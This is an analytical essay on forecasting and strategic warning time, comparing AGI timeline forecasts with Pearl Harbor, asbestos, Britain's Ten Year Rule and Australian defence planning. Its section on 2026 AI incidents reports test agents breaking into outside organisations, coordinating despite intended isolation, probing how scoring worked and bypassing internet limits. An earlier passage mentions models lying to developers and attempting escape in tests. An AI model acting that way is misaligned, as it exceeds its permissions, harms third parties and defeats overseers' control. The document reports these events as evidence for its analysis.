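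If a threat has a 5% chance of arriving each year, the average wait is about 20 years, but the chance that it arrives within eight years is 34%. A government that starts an eight-year programme today therefore has about a one in three chance of finishing too late. If it waits ten years before starting and the threat still hasn't arrived, its chance of finishing too late is the same.

For most technologies, the hazard rate changes over time. For the atomic bomb, it rose when Hahn and Strassmann split uranium in December 1938, and again when Szilárd and Zinn counted the neutrons that fission released. Only a forecaster who knew of those results and understood them could have shortened her forecast in response. So a forecast gives warning only if something raises the hazard rate, the forecaster notices, and enough time is left to prepare.

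### The record of long-range forecasts

Few people have checked old technology forecasts systematically. In *How Feasible Is Long-Range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for collections of forecasts reaching ten years or more ahead and found little he could learn from. The forecasts were often too vague to score and rarely included probabilities.

In 1967, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they thought very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, reports that judges counted fewer than half of them as both right and on time, but that about 80% of those in computing and communications were right. Albright links that success to the long, steady improvement of the underlying components.

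This is good evidence that a sustained trend helps with forecasting, and it counts against the view that nobody can foresee anything. It is weaker evidence that people can predict dates. Kahn and Wiener allowed 33 years for each innovation to appear, so a forecast could be correct and still be useless to anyone who needed to know the decade. More than half of the forecasts they called "very likely" failed, which also suggests they were quite overconfident.

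### What forecasters expect of AI

AI researchers' forecasts can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In 2016, in the best-known early survey, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 352 researchers who had presented at two leading conferences. They asked some of them when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the combined answers gave a 50% chance within 44 years. They asked others when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply, and the combined chance reached 50% only after 121 years.

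An occupation consists of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. The 77-year gap may be partly due to the questionnaire. The people asked about occupations first gave dates for several particular jobs, which may have pushed their final answer later. A government's estimate of how long it could wait would have depended heavily on which number it took as the expert view.

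Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers both questions again in 2023. The researchers' forecast was 2047 when they were asked about tasks and 2116 when they were asked about occupations. The forecast for tasks was thirteen years earlier than the one the same question had produced in 2022.

Other forecasters use other methods. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, surveys a panel of experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-range questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI. The website Metaculus combines the predictions of anyone who takes part. The AI Futures Project produced *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes his own probabilities.

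| Forecast | Made in | Event | Middle date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | 2047 |
| Survey of AI researchers | 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
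| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April–May 2026 | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes a set of language, exam and video-game tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | One system passes a long conversation test, answers expert questions, writes code and assembles a complicated model car | October 2032 |
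| Kokotajlo, AI Futures Project | 2026 | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the forecasts define AGI. The Metaculus question is about one system that passes particular tests, while the institute's panel must consider every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel's forecast also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100. Its experts put the chance of that at 80%, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%.

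These forecasts also change. In the first half of the 2020s, the average Metaculus forecast for AGI went from about fifty years away to about five, which brought the expected date forward by some forty years. A government that had planned around the first forecast would have lost most of its expected lead time before it had any new law, budget or machine in place.

Experts and superforecasters have sometimes greatly underestimated AI progress. In a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. Two companies' systems did so in July 2025. But mathematics is one of the easier fields to train AI in, because a computer can check the answers, so this error does not prove that the same people are wrong about AGI. Some of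 the boldest forecasts have also moved to later dates. A few years ago, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027, and he has since pushed it back somewhat.

People may not even agree on when the forecast event has happened. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people would look back on the model as the point when AGI was created. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that, on a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, Astra scored 99.9% with software designed for it and 62.7% with the test's neutral software. The organisers said that even a perfect score would not prove AGI. The date of AGI may also differ from the date the threat arrives, since an AI system could do irreversible harm before it matches people at everything, or match them without doing such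 harm.

### A spread of dates, and sometimes an alert

The most useful part of a forecast is often the part that headlines leave out. Kokotajlo's middle date is 2030, but he gives a 10% chance that his event happens before 2027 ends and another 10% that it happens well after 2050. Divided by American presidential terms, his forecast looks like this:

| Period | Chance that it happens then | Chance if it has not happened before |
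|---|---|---|
| Term ending January 2029 | 28% | 28% |
| Next term | 35% | 49% |
| The term after that | 13% | 35% |
| Later | 24% | – |

The last column is the hazard rate for each four-year term. Unlike the die's, it rises and then falls. If nothing has happened by January 2033, the danger per term is lower from then on by Kokotajlo's numbers, presumably because the methods that looked promising in the 2020s would have failed by then. A forecast spread over several terms lets a planner divide effort between early and late dates, which a single predicted year does not.

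The forecast can't be used to choose a start date for an eight-year programme, except by showing that waiting is unsafe. It implies a 63% chance that the event comes before January 2033, and a programme started at the end of 2026 would finish almost two years after that date.

A forecaster can give a more precise warning when only a few steps are left and she can see them being taken. Fermi's team knew in the autumn of 1942 that its pile was close to a chain reaction, because the neutron counts rose with each layer the workers added. Most other physicists could not see the counts. METR needed similar access for its study of Anthropic, and the result surprised some of its own staff. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the best-informed outside forecasters, had expected AI to speed up progress by 15% to 30% in 2026, but the study found a doubling.

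An alert of this sort may come weeks or months before the threat arrives. That is enough time if people have already designed, tested and paid for a protection and only need to switch it on. The alert would be almost worthless in the first example, the alga, because four years of construction would still remain.

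## When signs appear, do people act on them?

A sign serves as a warning only once somebody accepts it. Nine days before the gas attack at Ypres, the French high command had a deserter's account of the plan but took no precautions. The best-known study of such a failure, about Pearl Harbor, suggests that foolishness is usually the wrong explanation, even when the inaction looks foolish in hindsight.

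### Pearl Harbor and the problem of noise

Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941. In *Pearl Harbor* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter found that American officials had plenty of signals beforehand, but these were scattered across several government agencies. Secrecy rules kept some from people who could have used them, and bureaucracy delayed others. Much of the other evidence, which she called "noise", pointed towards attacks elsewhere. History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter* lists Siberia, the Panama Canal and the Philippines among the possible targets. Earlier false alarms had also made the Americans less alert, and planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not win.

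On 27 November 1941, ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, the US Navy sent its Pacific commanders a message that it called a "war warning". The message listed the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as likely targets, but not Hawaii. The army's commander in Hawaii prepared for sabotage and parked his aircraft close together so that they would be easier to guard, which also made them easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack, radar operators detected the Japanese planes nearly an hour before the first bombs fell, but the officer they telephoned thought they were American bombers due from California.

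A competent analyst can see a real signal and stay unconvinced, as an invented example shows. Suppose she thinks there is a 2% chance that the enemy will attack a certain harbour this month. She then sees a sign that appears in 80% of months with an attack and 10% of months without one. Her estimate should rise to about 14%. If she raises the alarm every time she reaches that level, six out of seven alarms will be false. Three independent signs of the same quality should raise her estimate to 91%. But if three analysts in separate offices each see only one of the signs, each will stop at 14% and none will think an attack is likely. The signs must be independent because three reports from the same diplomat add little more evidence than one.

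Even a 14% chance of attack can be enough to act on. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats the analyst's problem as a choice between alerting her superiors now and waiting to learn more. In the simplest version, she should raise the alarm if the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of an attack, is greater than the harm from a false alarm. At 14%, the preventable harm has to be at least about seven times the harm from a false alarm. A lower chance of attack is enough when a false alarm would do less harm. The Americans who detected the first Soviet bomb test, for example, could follow up a 112th alert after 111 false ones because each check took few resources.

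Some historians think Wohlstetter blamed noise too much. David Kahn argued in *The Intelligence Failure of Pearl Harbor* (1991) that American intelligence had too few signals, because no intercepted message referred to an attack on Pearl Harbor. If he is right, better analysis would not have helped much, and the Americans needed more spies and codebreakers.

The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, listed other causes, which SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes. People assume that somebody else is dealing with a danger, procrastinate, or disagree among themselves until it is too late. They also fail to "rise to the occasion until they are sure it is the occasion". An article from the US Army War College, *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, concludes that military plans should let leaders respond to ambiguous warnings, because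 a clear one may never come.

### The smoke-filled room

Psychologists have run laboratory studies of Schelling's point about certainty. For *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) invited male Columbia students to an interview and asked them to fill in a questionnaire while they waited. Smoke then began to enter the room through a small wall vent, and the experimenters watched through one-way glass to see whether anyone would leave and report it. They ended the trial if nobody had done so after six minutes, when the smoke was thick enough to make it hard to see.

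| Who was in the room | Number of trials | Trials in which someone reported the smoke |
|---|---|---|
| One student | 24 | 18 (75%) |
| Three students, none of whom knew about the experiment | 8 | 3 (38%) |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10 | 1 (10%) |

If each student in a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a student alone, someone would have reported it in 98% of the groups. The students who did not report it said they had not thought it was a fire, not that they had been embarrassed. They suggested steam, smog or, in two cases, a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. Latané and Darley concluded that each student had taken the others' calm as evidence that nothing was wrong, while the others did the same with his.

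Later studies broadly support the finding that people are less likely to help when others are present, though the effect depends on the situation, according to FORRT's *Bystander Effect*. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined several decades of such experiments and found that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. That is one reason for caution about applying the smoke experiment to disasters. Another is that governments, unlike groups of students, employ people to report signs of danger. But an agency can also assume that another agency is dealing with the problem, and governments watch each other for signs of alarm.

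### Is there a fire alarm for AGI?

In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, used the smoke experiment to argue against waiting for a sign that AGI is near. In his view, a fire alarm is useful mainly because it creates *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. An alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, since most alarms are false, but it lets people leave the building without looking foolish. Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no such alarm, because people could dispute any sign short of a working AGI. Those who wanted to act would therefore always feel they might be worrying too early.

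One of his reasons is that a milestone loses its meaning when a machine reaches it. Some people had expected that a computer would need something close to general intelligence to become world chess champion. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, they mostly learned that chess was easier for computers than they had thought. Another is that researchers judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard because the easy problems are already solved.

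Yudkowsky also doubted that confident statements about distant dates were based on any real model of progress. At a conference where a panel of well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was far off, he asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI would not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers, including a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything.

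He proposed a test for people who think the evidence is still too uncertain to act on. He asked them to imagine that they and everyone else believe there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years, and that everyone agrees on what to do about it. If acting would then feel much easier, uncertainty about the date was not what was holding them back.

Katja Grace replied in 2021 on the website of AI Impacts, a research project she helped found. She tentatively accepted that embarrassment makes people less cautious, but not that they need an alarm to free them from it. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people in groups stayed where they were even though a fire alarm was also ringing. She thinks real alarms work for ordinary reasons. They wake people who are asleep, they are unbearably loud, and in schools and dormitories anyone who stays will anger somebody in authority.

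Grace thinks concern about a danger usually grows gradually. A few people raise it early and accept the embarrassment, others then find it easier to join them, and the evidence builds up while everyone argues. Her examples include the ozone layer, climate change, Covid-19 and recombinant DNA, where a few scientists' worries about certain experiments led to the 1975 Asilomar conference on safety rules. She found no single event in any of these cases that convinced everybody. She also doubts that the smoke experiment proves a bias. The smoke was harmless, so the groups that ignored it were right, and three people who all doubt a sign may have better grounds for staying than one person who doubts it alone.

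Yudkowsky and Grace agree that people should act on the evidence they already have, but disagree about whether more evidence will change anything. Yudkowsky expected most people to stay roughly as uncertain as they were until very near the end, whereas Grace expects both the evidence and the public conversation to keep developing. If Grace is right, there will be some warning, but concern can still grow too slowly. It took thirteen years to go from the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer to a treaty that required cuts in them.

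The events of 2026 partly support each of them. No sign has settled the argument about AGI. In September, OpenAI's president suggested that GPT-6 Astra might mark its arrival, and the psychologist Gary Marcus disputed this, according to Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026). That month Yann LeCun was still calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026).

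Yudkowsky was less accurate about who would worry. He expected the heads of major AI groups to keep dismissing the danger until the end. Some still do, but others have raised concerns without waiting for the whole field to agree. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him.

Public concern about AI has also grown unevenly. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025), a Pew Research Center report, found that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Almost all of that rise came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and opinion then barely moved for two years while AI improved a great deal. People seem to have reacted more to one striking product than to accumulating evidence.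 The question covers every kind of worry about AI, including jobs and privacy, so it is only a rough guide to what people think about AGI.

### A century of warnings about asbestos

Asbestos is an extreme case of concern that grew gradually. David Gee and Morris Greenberg wrote the chapter on it in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), the European Environment Agency's collection of cases in which governments were slow to respond to evidence of harm.

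| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1898 | Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, warns that asbestos dust harms workers. |
| 1906 | A French report describes about fifty deaths among workers at an asbestos textile factory. |
| 1911 and 1917 | British officials look at the evidence and decide that it does not justify further action. |
| 1930 | A British government study finds lung disease in two-thirds of long-serving workers at one factory. |
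| 1931 | Britain regulates dust in asbestos factories, but enforces the rules poorly. |
| 1955 | Richard Doll shows that asbestos workers have a high risk of lung cancer. |
| 1999 | Britain and the European Union agree to ban the remaining uses. |

The first British rules came 33 years after Deane's warning, and a ban came about a century after it. The long delay between exposure and illness made the evidence easier to doubt. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, usually appears decades after a person breathes in the fibres, so each year's deaths reflected the much smaller industry of an earlier generation. By the time the full harm was visible, nobody could prevent it for the people who had already breathed the dust. Gee and Greenberg cite a Dutch estimate that a ban in 1965, when scientists already had good reason to suspect the link with mesothelioma, would have saved about 34,000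 lives in the Netherlands compared with the ban in 1993.

Studying only late responses cannot show how often early warnings turn out to be wrong. In a chapter of the agency's second volume, published in 2013, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms. They found only four in which governments had clearly acted against a danger that was not real. One was the 1976 American programme that vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu pandemic that never came.

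Hansen and Tickner excluded alarms that led to no regulation, and many of their other cases were still unresolved, so their result doesn't mean that 5% of alarms are false. They did show that critics of precaution had greatly overstated their list of false alarms. The result also fits with Pearl Harbor better than it first seems. Military analysts raise many alarms, and most prove false within days, whereas regulators usually demand so much evidence before acting that few of their alarms are false and many are late.

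### What earlier warning shots changed

A limited disaster might move governments faster than evidence alone. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists events that campaigners cited when arguing for action against some danger, and rates how relevant each event was to that danger.

| Event | Relevance | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Press reports reveal that doctors in Tuskegee left men with syphilis untreated, 1972 | High | National Research Act on experiments with human subjects, 1974 |
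| Scientists report the ozone hole, 1985 | High | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
| Chernobyl reactor explosion, 1986 | High | Two treaties on nuclear accidents, and the closure of Italy's nuclear plants |
| Exxon Valdez oil spill, 1989 | High | Oil Pollution Act, 1990 |
| Mad cow disease in people, 1995 | Low | Growing European opposition to genetically modified crops, and an unofficial moratorium on them |
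| Covid-19, which may have come from a laboratory, 2019 | Unclear | No significant change in policy on risky virus research |

Four of these events brought relevant action within about two years, so societies do sometimes learn from a shock. But the list includes only events that campaigners managed to use, and leaves out accidents that nobody noticed. Some of the action would also have happened anyway. Utilities had cancelled many American nuclear plants before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. AI Impacts counts the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer as a result of the ozone hole, but governments signed it two months before scientists reported the hole.

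The mad cow case is the oddest, because the disease came from feeding cattle meat-and-bone meal and had nothing to do with genetic modification. Europeans lost trust in their food regulators, which helped an existing campaign against modified crops.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect warning shots from AI to go wrong in similar ways. *Will there be warning shots?* (2025), a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that the signs will be ambiguous. AI systems had already lied to their developers and tried to escape in tests, but this caused little concern, partly because it happened only some of the time and in artificial settings. The page also argues that a superintelligent system would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive and learn from. Any disaster they did survive would therefore come from a weaker system, and they might draw the wrong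 lesson from it. If a terrorist used AI to make a pathogen, for example, AI companies could argue that the world needed better AI to defend itself.

The third argument is that societies respond badly to shocks unless somebody has prepared the response. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew Iraq's government, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. If Anyone Builds It contrasts this with NASA's response to the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967. The engineers understood their spacecraft well enough to trace the probable causes and fix them, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. AI developers cannot trace a system's behaviour to its causes like this, so they would learn less from an accident.

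### The AI incidents of 2026

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents whose hacking skills OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined in, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from each other. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026).

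These incidents count as warning shots. They did limited harm, but more capable agents acting together against their developer's wishes could do far more harm. The incidents were also harder to dismiss than the earlier laboratory results because the victims were real organisations.

The companies responded within weeks. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills and had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

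The pauses did not last. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in its highest category of cybersecurity risk on 1 September and began releasing it two days later, less than eight weeks after the attack. On 20 September another OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access during training, and by 25 September the company had again paused training of its most capable models. The Press Trust of India links this pause to the 20 September incident (*OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026), while the Associated Press links it to other incidents during the summer (*OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, 2026).

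On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) that OpenAI had taken a more expensive step, dropping its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits.

The American government did less. In mid-September President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, according to Axios. On 29 September he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord* (Associated Press, 2026) described it as an agreement to "self-police". On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to *Trump Names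 National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (Gizmodo, 2026). The next day the New York City Council held a hearing on AI risks.

It is hard to say how much of this the Hugging Face attack caused. Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that the Federal Trade Commission began investigating AI companies before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, so the investigation may not have been a response to it. OpenAI had another reason for caution in August, since it could not rule out that Astra had reached the highest risk category. The repeated incidents probably mattered more than any single one.

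Still, the record is better than *If Anyone Builds It* led readers to expect. Nobody dismissed the signs, and OpenAI gave up training time and a product release, which cost it money. The response also mostly addressed the right problem, agents that exceed their limits, and politicians were soon talking about superintelligence as well as computer security. The prediction that action would be weak was more accurate. Each company chose its own measures and decided for itself when to lift them, and the first round of measures did not prevent the incident of 20 September.

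The lack of a new federal law by early October is not strong evidence of failure. Congress took seventeen months to pass the Oil Pollution Act after the Exxon Valdez spill and two years to pass the National Research Act after the Tuskegee revelations, and people now regard both laws as successes. But oil tankers did not become much more dangerous during those delays, whereas an AI capability would grow 64-fold in two years if it doubled every four months.

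## What happened when defence planners counted on ten years' warning?

Britain, from 1919, and Australia, from the early 1970s, planned their armed forces on the assumption that a major war or attack was at least ten years away. Britain dropped the assumption seven and a half years before the Second World War. Australia dropped it in 2020 and has not been attacked since, so Britain's experience is the better test of what happens when such an assumption fails.

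### The Ten Year Rule

In August 1919, nine months after the First World War ended, the British cabinet told the army, navy and air force to budget on the assumption that the British Empire would fight no great war for ten years. The Ten Year Rule, as people later called it, was mainly a way to cut spending. The forecast was correct, as no great war had begun by August 1929.

In 1928 Winston Churchill, who then ran the Treasury, persuaded the cabinet to restart the ten years each day. Ministers were to review the rule every year, but it would stay in force until they cancelled it. Arthur Balfour, a former prime minister, objected that nobody could ever rule out a war within the next ten years, and that being nine and a half years away from readiness would be dangerous.

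Under the 1919 version, planners in 1925 had four years left, and the number fell every year, but under the 1928 version they always had ten. If a naval programme takes eight years and the next war is always assumed to be ten years off, the last safe date to start is always two years away, however long the planners wait. A rolling rule therefore stays in force until somebody cancels it.

The forecaster with the twenty-sided die also gives the same answer every year, but her answer is an average, whereas planners using the Ten Year Rule assumed they had at least ten years.

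Britain went to war on 3 September 1939, so the assumption that it would not fight a major war within ten years stopped being true on 3 September 1929. Nothing happened that day to show the change. Hitler's party held 12 of the 491 seats in the German parliament, and the British cabinet kept the ten-year rule for another two and a half years.

By 1931 some of the people responsible for the rule had stopped believing in it. The head of the navy, Sir Frederick Field, reported in April that no port in the Empire was adequately defended. Field was also asking for money, but the prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, wanted to drop the rule too. MacDonald's foreign secretary, Arthur Henderson, succeeded in keeping it. After Japan invaded Manchuria in September and attacked Shanghai early in 1932, the heads of the armed forces protested again. The cabinet cancelled the rule on 23 March 1932 but added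 that this did not justify higher spending during the Depression. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, follows the historian Stephen Roskill in dating the rule's end to November 1933, when the government began to act on the change.

The warning that led Britain to end the rule came from Japan, ten months before Hitler took power. Japan attacked Britain in December 1941, almost ten years after that warning, but war with Germany came much sooner.

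### Seven and a half years

The official history of British rearmament, Gibbs's *Grand Strategy*, shows how slowly the government moved from cancelling the rule to making new plans.

| Date | What the government did | Time left before war |
|---|---|---|
| March 1932 | Cancelled the rule | 7 years 5 months |
| November 1933 | Set up a committee to list what the forces lacked | 5 years 10 months |
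| July 1935 | Asked for plans that fitted the new dangers | 4 years 1 month |
| Early spring 1936 | Adopted those plans | About 3½ years |

The committee of 1933 began by trying to complete programmes left over from the 1920s, such as an air force of 52 squadrons for home defence. Gibbs argues that these programmes would have been out of date even if completed, because they dated from a more peaceful time. Ministers found this hard to admit. Like most of the public, they could accept the slaughter of 1914–18 only if it had ended war for good, and they did not want to plan for another one.

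So Britain did have ten years, counted from September 1929. It took two and a half years to cancel the rule and four more to adopt new plans, which left three and a half for building.

Three and a half years was about enough for one modern weapon.

| Weapon | Work started | In service | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane fighter | Design, 1934 | December 1937 | Over 3 years |
| Spitfire fighter | Design, late 1934 | August 1938 | Under 4 years |
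| Aircraft carrier *Illustrious* | Construction, April 1937 | May 1940 | 3 years 1 month |
| Battleship *King George V* | Construction, January 1937 | December 1940 | 3 years 11 months |

A pilot needed about a year of training before joining a squadron. The fighters were ready for the war because their designers had started before the government adopted its new plans, but the ships were late.

The time needed for a whole fleet also depends on how many ships the yards can build at once. If a navy needs twenty ships and each takes four years, it can have them all in four years with twenty building berths, but needs eight years with ten. A country that lets half its yards close therefore doubles its response time, even if each ship takes no longer to build than before.

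*British Naval Policy*, a history on the website GlobalSecurity, describes how a shortage of warship orders hurt Britain's shipbuilding, steel and engineering industries, along with its specialised makers of guns and ammunition. In 1934 a body set up by the shipbuilding industry bought the Palmers yard at Jarrow, which had built warships for decades, and closed it. By 1938 British steelworks could not make enough armour plate, and the navy ordered some from Czechoslovakia. The Depression also cut orders for merchant ships, so the ten-year rule was only one cause of the decline.

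Defence funding recovered much faster than capacity. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *The fourth arm of defence*, spending on the armed services rose from £113.9 million in 1934–35 to £382.5 million in 1938–39, the largest peacetime increase in British history. As a share of national income, it rose from about 2.8% to 7.7%.

### How much was the rule to blame?

Historians used to blame the Ten Year Rule for most of Britain's weakness in the 1930s. Gibbs names it as one of three causes of the gaps that the 1933 committee found, along with the hopeful foreign policy that made the rule seem reasonable and the postwar shortage of money. In the 1980s the historian John Ferris went further, arguing that the rule had little effect on the forces' plans before 1924. But from about 1925, the Treasury used it to hold down military budgets.

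Some of the worst gaps in Britain's defences had causes other than the ten-year rule. Naval treaties barred Britain from starting new battleships until 1937, and builders laid down *King George V* on 1 January that year. In the winter of 1937–38, almost six years after the rule ended, ministers decided against a large role for the army on the continent. They reversed that decision early in 1939, which left the army only months to prepare for a war there.

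The rule also saved money when Britain was short of it. A larger force in the 1920s would have had no great war to fight, and much of its equipment would have been useless by 1939. The Bristol Bulldog, the air force's main fighter in 1932, was a biplane with a top speed of about 175 miles an hour, half that of the Spitfire. Early work can lose its value as knowledge improves, so a thousand extra Bulldogs would have been a poor use of money. British planners also counted financial strength as a "fourth arm of defence" because they expected to win a long war if they could avoid losing a short one, and by that reasoning the money saved in the 1920s was also preparation.

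This is a good defence of buying few aircraft in the 1920s, but a weaker one of losing shipyards, gunmakers and skilled workers, which become obsolete more slowly and take longer to replace. It also does not excuse keeping the rule after 1929, or the four years ministers took to adopt new plans after the rule ended.

### Radar, 1935–1940

Radar, Britain's best-prepared defence in 1940, began as research. In 1934 A. P. Rowe, an official at the Air Ministry, searched its files for ideas about stopping bombers and found very little. The ministry formed a scientific committee under the chemist Henry Tizard, and asked Robert Watson-Watt, who ran a radio research station, whether a radio beam could disable an aircraft or its crew. Watson-Watt's assistant, Arnold Wilkins, calculated that it could not, but that an aircraft would reflect enough radio energy for a receiver on the ground to detect it.

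On 26 February 1935 Wilkins and Watson-Watt tested the idea near Daventry, in the English Midlands. A bomber flew back and forth through the beam of a BBC transmitter while they watched a receiver in a van, and they could detect the plane up to about eight miles away. By the end of the year the Treasury had agreed to pay for the first five stations of a coastal network called Chain Home.

In 1936, before most of the stations existed, the air force began experimenting with ways to guide fighters towards approaching bombers. About twenty stations were working when war broke out, four and a half years after the test. In the summer of 1940 they could detect German formations gathering over northern France, so British fighters could wait on the ground until controllers knew where to send them.

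Britain began work on radar when there was already some warning of war, but before war was certain. Hitler had been in power for two years by the time of the Daventry test, and Germany announced the existence of its air force the following month. But most British ministers still hoped to avoid a war, and the full rearmament plans were a year away. The early steps were also cheap. The Treasury paid for a test, then for five stations and then for the rest of the chain, so it never had to commit a large sum to an untried idea.

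Earlier research on the same problem was less successful. While the Ten Year Rule was in force, the army built concrete "sound mirrors" on the Kent coast, the largest 200 feet long, to pick up the noise of distant aircraft engines. Aircraft became so fast that the mirrors gave only a few minutes' warning, and radar made them useless. If Britain had built a whole chain of mirrors in 1930, the money would have been wasted.

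### Australia's strategic warning time

Australia's assumption of ten years' warning rested on better evidence than Britain's. *Deterrence through denial* (Dibb and Brabin-Smith, 2021), by two former senior defence officials, traces the idea to secret planning papers of the early 1970s. The government explained publicly in 1987 that no country in the region had the ships, aircraft and troops for a sustained assault on Australia, that none could acquire them in secret, and that learning to use them would take many years.

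Unlike the British rule, which was a guess about whether other countries would want a war, the Australian rule was an estimate of how long an enemy would need to become able to fight one. Analysts could check it by counting ships. In the meantime, Australia would keep a "core force" with the skills to expand when conditions worsened. The secret guidance of 1983 described this as "not without risks", since it depended on the government acting on the warning.

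The estimate could still become wrong quickly. Once a country has built the ships and missiles it needs, the time required to build them no longer provides any warning. Whether it attacks then depends only on its intentions, which can change within months. China's military strength grew enormously over two decades, yet Australia's 2016 defence white paper implied that no major attack was likely for twenty years.

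Four years later, the government abandoned even the ten-year assumption. The Australian Department of Defence's *2020 Defence Strategic Update* defines strategic warning time as the time an adversary would need to launch a major attack once its intent is known. Long-range missiles and cyber weapons had shortened that time, and neighbouring forces could deploy faster. Some hostile acts short of war, such as economic coercion, were already happening. The department concluded that Australia could no longer count on having time to adjust its forces gradually or build up supplies of fuel and specialised munitions.

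Dibb and Brabin-Smith still expect Australia to get some warning, but a much shorter and perhaps ambiguous one. They also cite the political scientist Richard Betts, who found that intelligence agencies usually raise the alarm before a surprise attack, but leaders are slow to respond. Leaders sometimes have good reason to wait, because mobilising troops can worsen a crisis and bring on the war they hope to avoid. Work on shipyards or fuel stocks in quiet years carries less of this risk.

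Australia has replaced the ten-year assumption with regular reviews. The department's *Defence Strategic Review* (2023) found the armed forces "not fully fit for purpose" and recommended a new national strategy every two years. Its *National Defence Strategy* (2024) confirmed that Australia no longer had ten years' warning and centred its planning on deterring an attack on the country. Its *2026 National Defence Strategy* (2026), released that April, added A$53 billion over ten years and put more weight on domestic arms production, preparedness and the ability to fight with limited help from allies.

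Critics doubt that Australia's defence spending matches the government's warnings. In *Australia's National Defence Strategy*, Hellyer (2026) notes that every major defence document since 2020 has described a worsening world, yet the defence budget has stayed between 1.9% and 2.1% of national income for nine years. The government now plans to spend A$73.3 billion in 2028–29, only A$3.3 billion more than the previous government planned in 2020 for that year. In *2026 National Defence Strategy*, the retired air marshal John Harvey says he thinks the 2026 strategy is stronger on preparedness, but criticises it for including little on how to deter a particular enemy in a crisis that comes at short notice.

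The flat budget may be reasonable, since the 2020 update called a major war in the region unlikely. But the budget shows that a government can drop a warning assumption and still change its preparations slowly, as Britain did after 1932.

### When is it safe to count on a warning?

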